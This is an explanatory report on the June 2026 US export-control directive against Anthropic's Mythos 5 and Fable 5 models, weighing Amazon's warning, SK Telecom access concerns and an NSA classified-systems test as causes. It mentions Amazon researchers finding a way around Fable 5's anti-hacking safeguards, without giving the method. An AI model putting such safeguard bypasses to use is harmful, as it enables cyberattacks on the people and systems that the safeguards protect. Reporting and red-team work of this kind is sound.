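The US government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, and many people concluded that the NSA's test had frightened officials into acting. No official appears to have said so publicly. Officials and press reports cite Amazon's discovery of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and concern about who had access to Mythos abroad. The test may have made some officials more willing to act, but the timing is weak evidence that it did.

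### What the directive ordered

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Axios reported that Anthropic would need a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign person inside the United States access to it. The government counts giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, as Herrera and Nolan explain in *The week that changed AI* (Fortune, 2026). The order therefore covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

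The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei telephoned him that night after realising the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

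Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the letter. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026), and Bloomberg later published a copy. The Washington Post's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that the letter relied on powers over technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency. The letter did not say what specifically had alarmed the government.

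The directive named only the two models released in June. Anthropic said that its other models would stay available, which would include Mythos Preview. International Business Times UK reported that allies kept the preview version, although the UK's AI Security Institute was locked out of the new models. The headline of the outlet's second article said that about 200 firms "retain" access to the unrestricted model, but the article's opening said they had lost it. Both could be true if the firms kept Mythos Preview and lost Mythos 5.

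### Amazon's warning

The best-documented cause is a call on 11 June, in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had mentioned the problem on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). If so, officials may already have had doubts about the model.

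Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The letter followed that evening.

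David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on X over the weekend that the government had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon*). A senior official was harsher, blaming the company's "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

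Anthropic agreed about what prompted the directive but disputed how much it mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that it understood the government to be worried about a way of bypassing the safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It called the directive a misunderstanding.

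Anthropic's statement does not mention the NSA or any test on classified systems. This is only weak evidence against a link, because Anthropic wrote the statement within hours of receiving a letter with little explanation, and probably would not have discussed a government customer's secret test anyway.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. If she was right, the warning does not fully explain such a drastic order, and officials may have had other concerns.

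### SK Telecom and the suspected link to China

On 13 June Semafor reported that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Semafor relied on one unnamed source and could not say which group it was or how it might have gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the controls.

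Two days later The Washington Post published a fuller account, citing two anonymous White House officials. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that Anthropic planned to add to Glasswing. Anthropic then disclosed that about 50 more had already received access, as Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* recounts. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

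Wired's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* identified the firm as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, and quoted the carrier's denial of any ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told Wired that Anthropic saw SK Telecom's access and Amazon's findings as separate matters.

Anthropic cut the carrier off when the government asked. Duncan reports that officials had considered export controls then but held back once Anthropic revoked access. This would explain how the administration could impose an unprecedented order within about a day of Amazon's warning, since it had been considering one for weeks.

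Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that the Post's story makes Amazon's warning look less decisive. The Post disclosed the connection itself, though, and a source close to Anthropic gave the story's central fact some support, telling Fortune that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications firm.

### Why the dates are weak evidence

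Many articles treated the one-day gap between Warner's remark and the directive as a sign that the test may have led to the ban. TechSpot, for instance, dated Rudd's briefing to 11 June, "one day before the export ban landed", and it-daily's *U.S. Export Controls on AI Models Escalate* said the policy came "shortly after the incident".

But 11 June is only when Warner mentioned the test in public. Rudd had spoken to him before that, and the test took place earlier still, possibly as early as April. Government agencies took part in the test, so the administration did not need a Senate hearing to learn the result. The directive could have come anywhere from a few days to about two months after the result.

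The two-month gap makes it harder to explain the directive by the test alone. During that time the administration approved the 111 additional organisations. A source close to Anthropic said the company told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5 on 9 June, and that the government did not object. If officials had already decided from the test that the model was too dangerous to spread, they would probably have objected. The new events that week were the release and Amazon's report of a weakness in the safeguards.

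Little evidence suggests that Warner's remark prompted the directive by making the result public. Hardly anyone noticed the remark at first, and neither Fortune nor Axios mentions the hearing in its reconstruction of the 24 hours before the directive.

The coincidence is also less striking given what else happened around then. In the first twelve days of June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing and released two models, Trump signed an executive order on AI testing, and Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory tests. A senator who wanted stricter rules had good reason to talk about Mythos that week, and almost anything he said about it would have come within days of an important decision.

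### The best case for a link

The strongest evidence for a link is the Post's report, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, that the NSA was pressing the administration for emergency export controls even before Anthropic released Fable 5. The agency's leaders presumably knew how Mythos had performed on classified systems. An agency that had watched a model find flaws in such systems within hours would have good reason to keep it from foreign governments, at least until someone had fixed the flaws.

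An administration official's remark to Axios on the night of the directive fits this. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's "national security apparatus" was hardened, which might take a few weeks. Someone who knew of unrepaired flaws in secret networks might well say that. In August, *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that the model's powers had "spooked" people inside the administration.

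None of these reports mentions the test as a reason. The Post linked the NSA's pressure to the growing list of Glasswing members. Anyone who had read Anthropic's April announcement could have wanted stronger government defences first. The NSA could also have based its view on its trials of Mythos on Microsoft software or on other work with the model.

The terms of the directive suggest that the test was not the main cause. The agencies had probably used Mythos Preview, which the directive did not restrict. If the government had been worried mainly about the result on classified systems, it would have had good reason to restrict that version. The directive makes more sense as a response to Fable 5, which anyone could use and whose safeguards now seemed doubtful, and to Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking screen.

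It is therefore plausible that the test added to the alarm, particularly at the NSA, and made officials take Amazon's warning more seriously. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that the test triggered the directive.

### The NSA loses access

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 because of the directive, Defense One reported. They lost it because the controls had led Anthropic to withdraw the model, not because the directive barred American officials from using it.

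Breaking Defense (2026), citing experts and other published reports, wrote that the shutdown was not thought to affect the preview version of Mythos used by the NSA. But Joshi's official said the red teams had lost Mythos altogether. These accounts conflict unless different parts of the agency had different arrangements.

The loss of access is mild evidence against the idea that officials issued the directive because of the test. If they had acted because Mythos found flaws in classified networks, they would have wanted the red teams to keep looking for more. They could have arranged an exception in advance, or at least warned the teams. But officials wrote the directive in a hurry and may not have thought about the agency's access. S&P Global (2026) reports that the directive also skipped the review by other departments that an ordinary export licence requires. The Defense Department, which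 includes the NSA, therefore did not have to approve it.

Some officials within the government also saw Mythos's skill at finding flaws as a reason to keep it. The New York Times reported in August that senior NSA officials had argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. They were discussing the Pentagon's separate ban on Anthropic, and the NSA was by then using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. An impressive test result could therefore have made officials want wider use of the model inside the government as well as less access abroad.

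### How the restriction ended

In their open letter of 14 June, the security experts asked the government to lift the directive, arguing that other leading models had the same weakness Amazon had reported. The government did not agree immediately. Anthropic's engineers travelled to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

The matter was finally settled through technical changes by Anthropic. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, reviewed the changes. A US official told Axios that both bodies found the first changes inadequate and that Anthropic made further fixes. The heads of the agencies involved gradually approved them, and the models returned on 1 July.

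These terms suggest that the safeguards were the main issue. If the government had been waiting to repair its own classified systems, changes to Anthropic's product would not have been enough. However, officials could have used the three weeks to patch their networks quietly.

The administration never published a full explanation. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick what analysis his department had done before the directive. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the directive before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When a member asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,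 not the NSA.

Kessler's phrase is broad enough to cover almost any worry about Mythos, including worries about the test. But S&P Global's report of the hearing does not mention the test, and no official appears to have given it as a reason for the ban since then.
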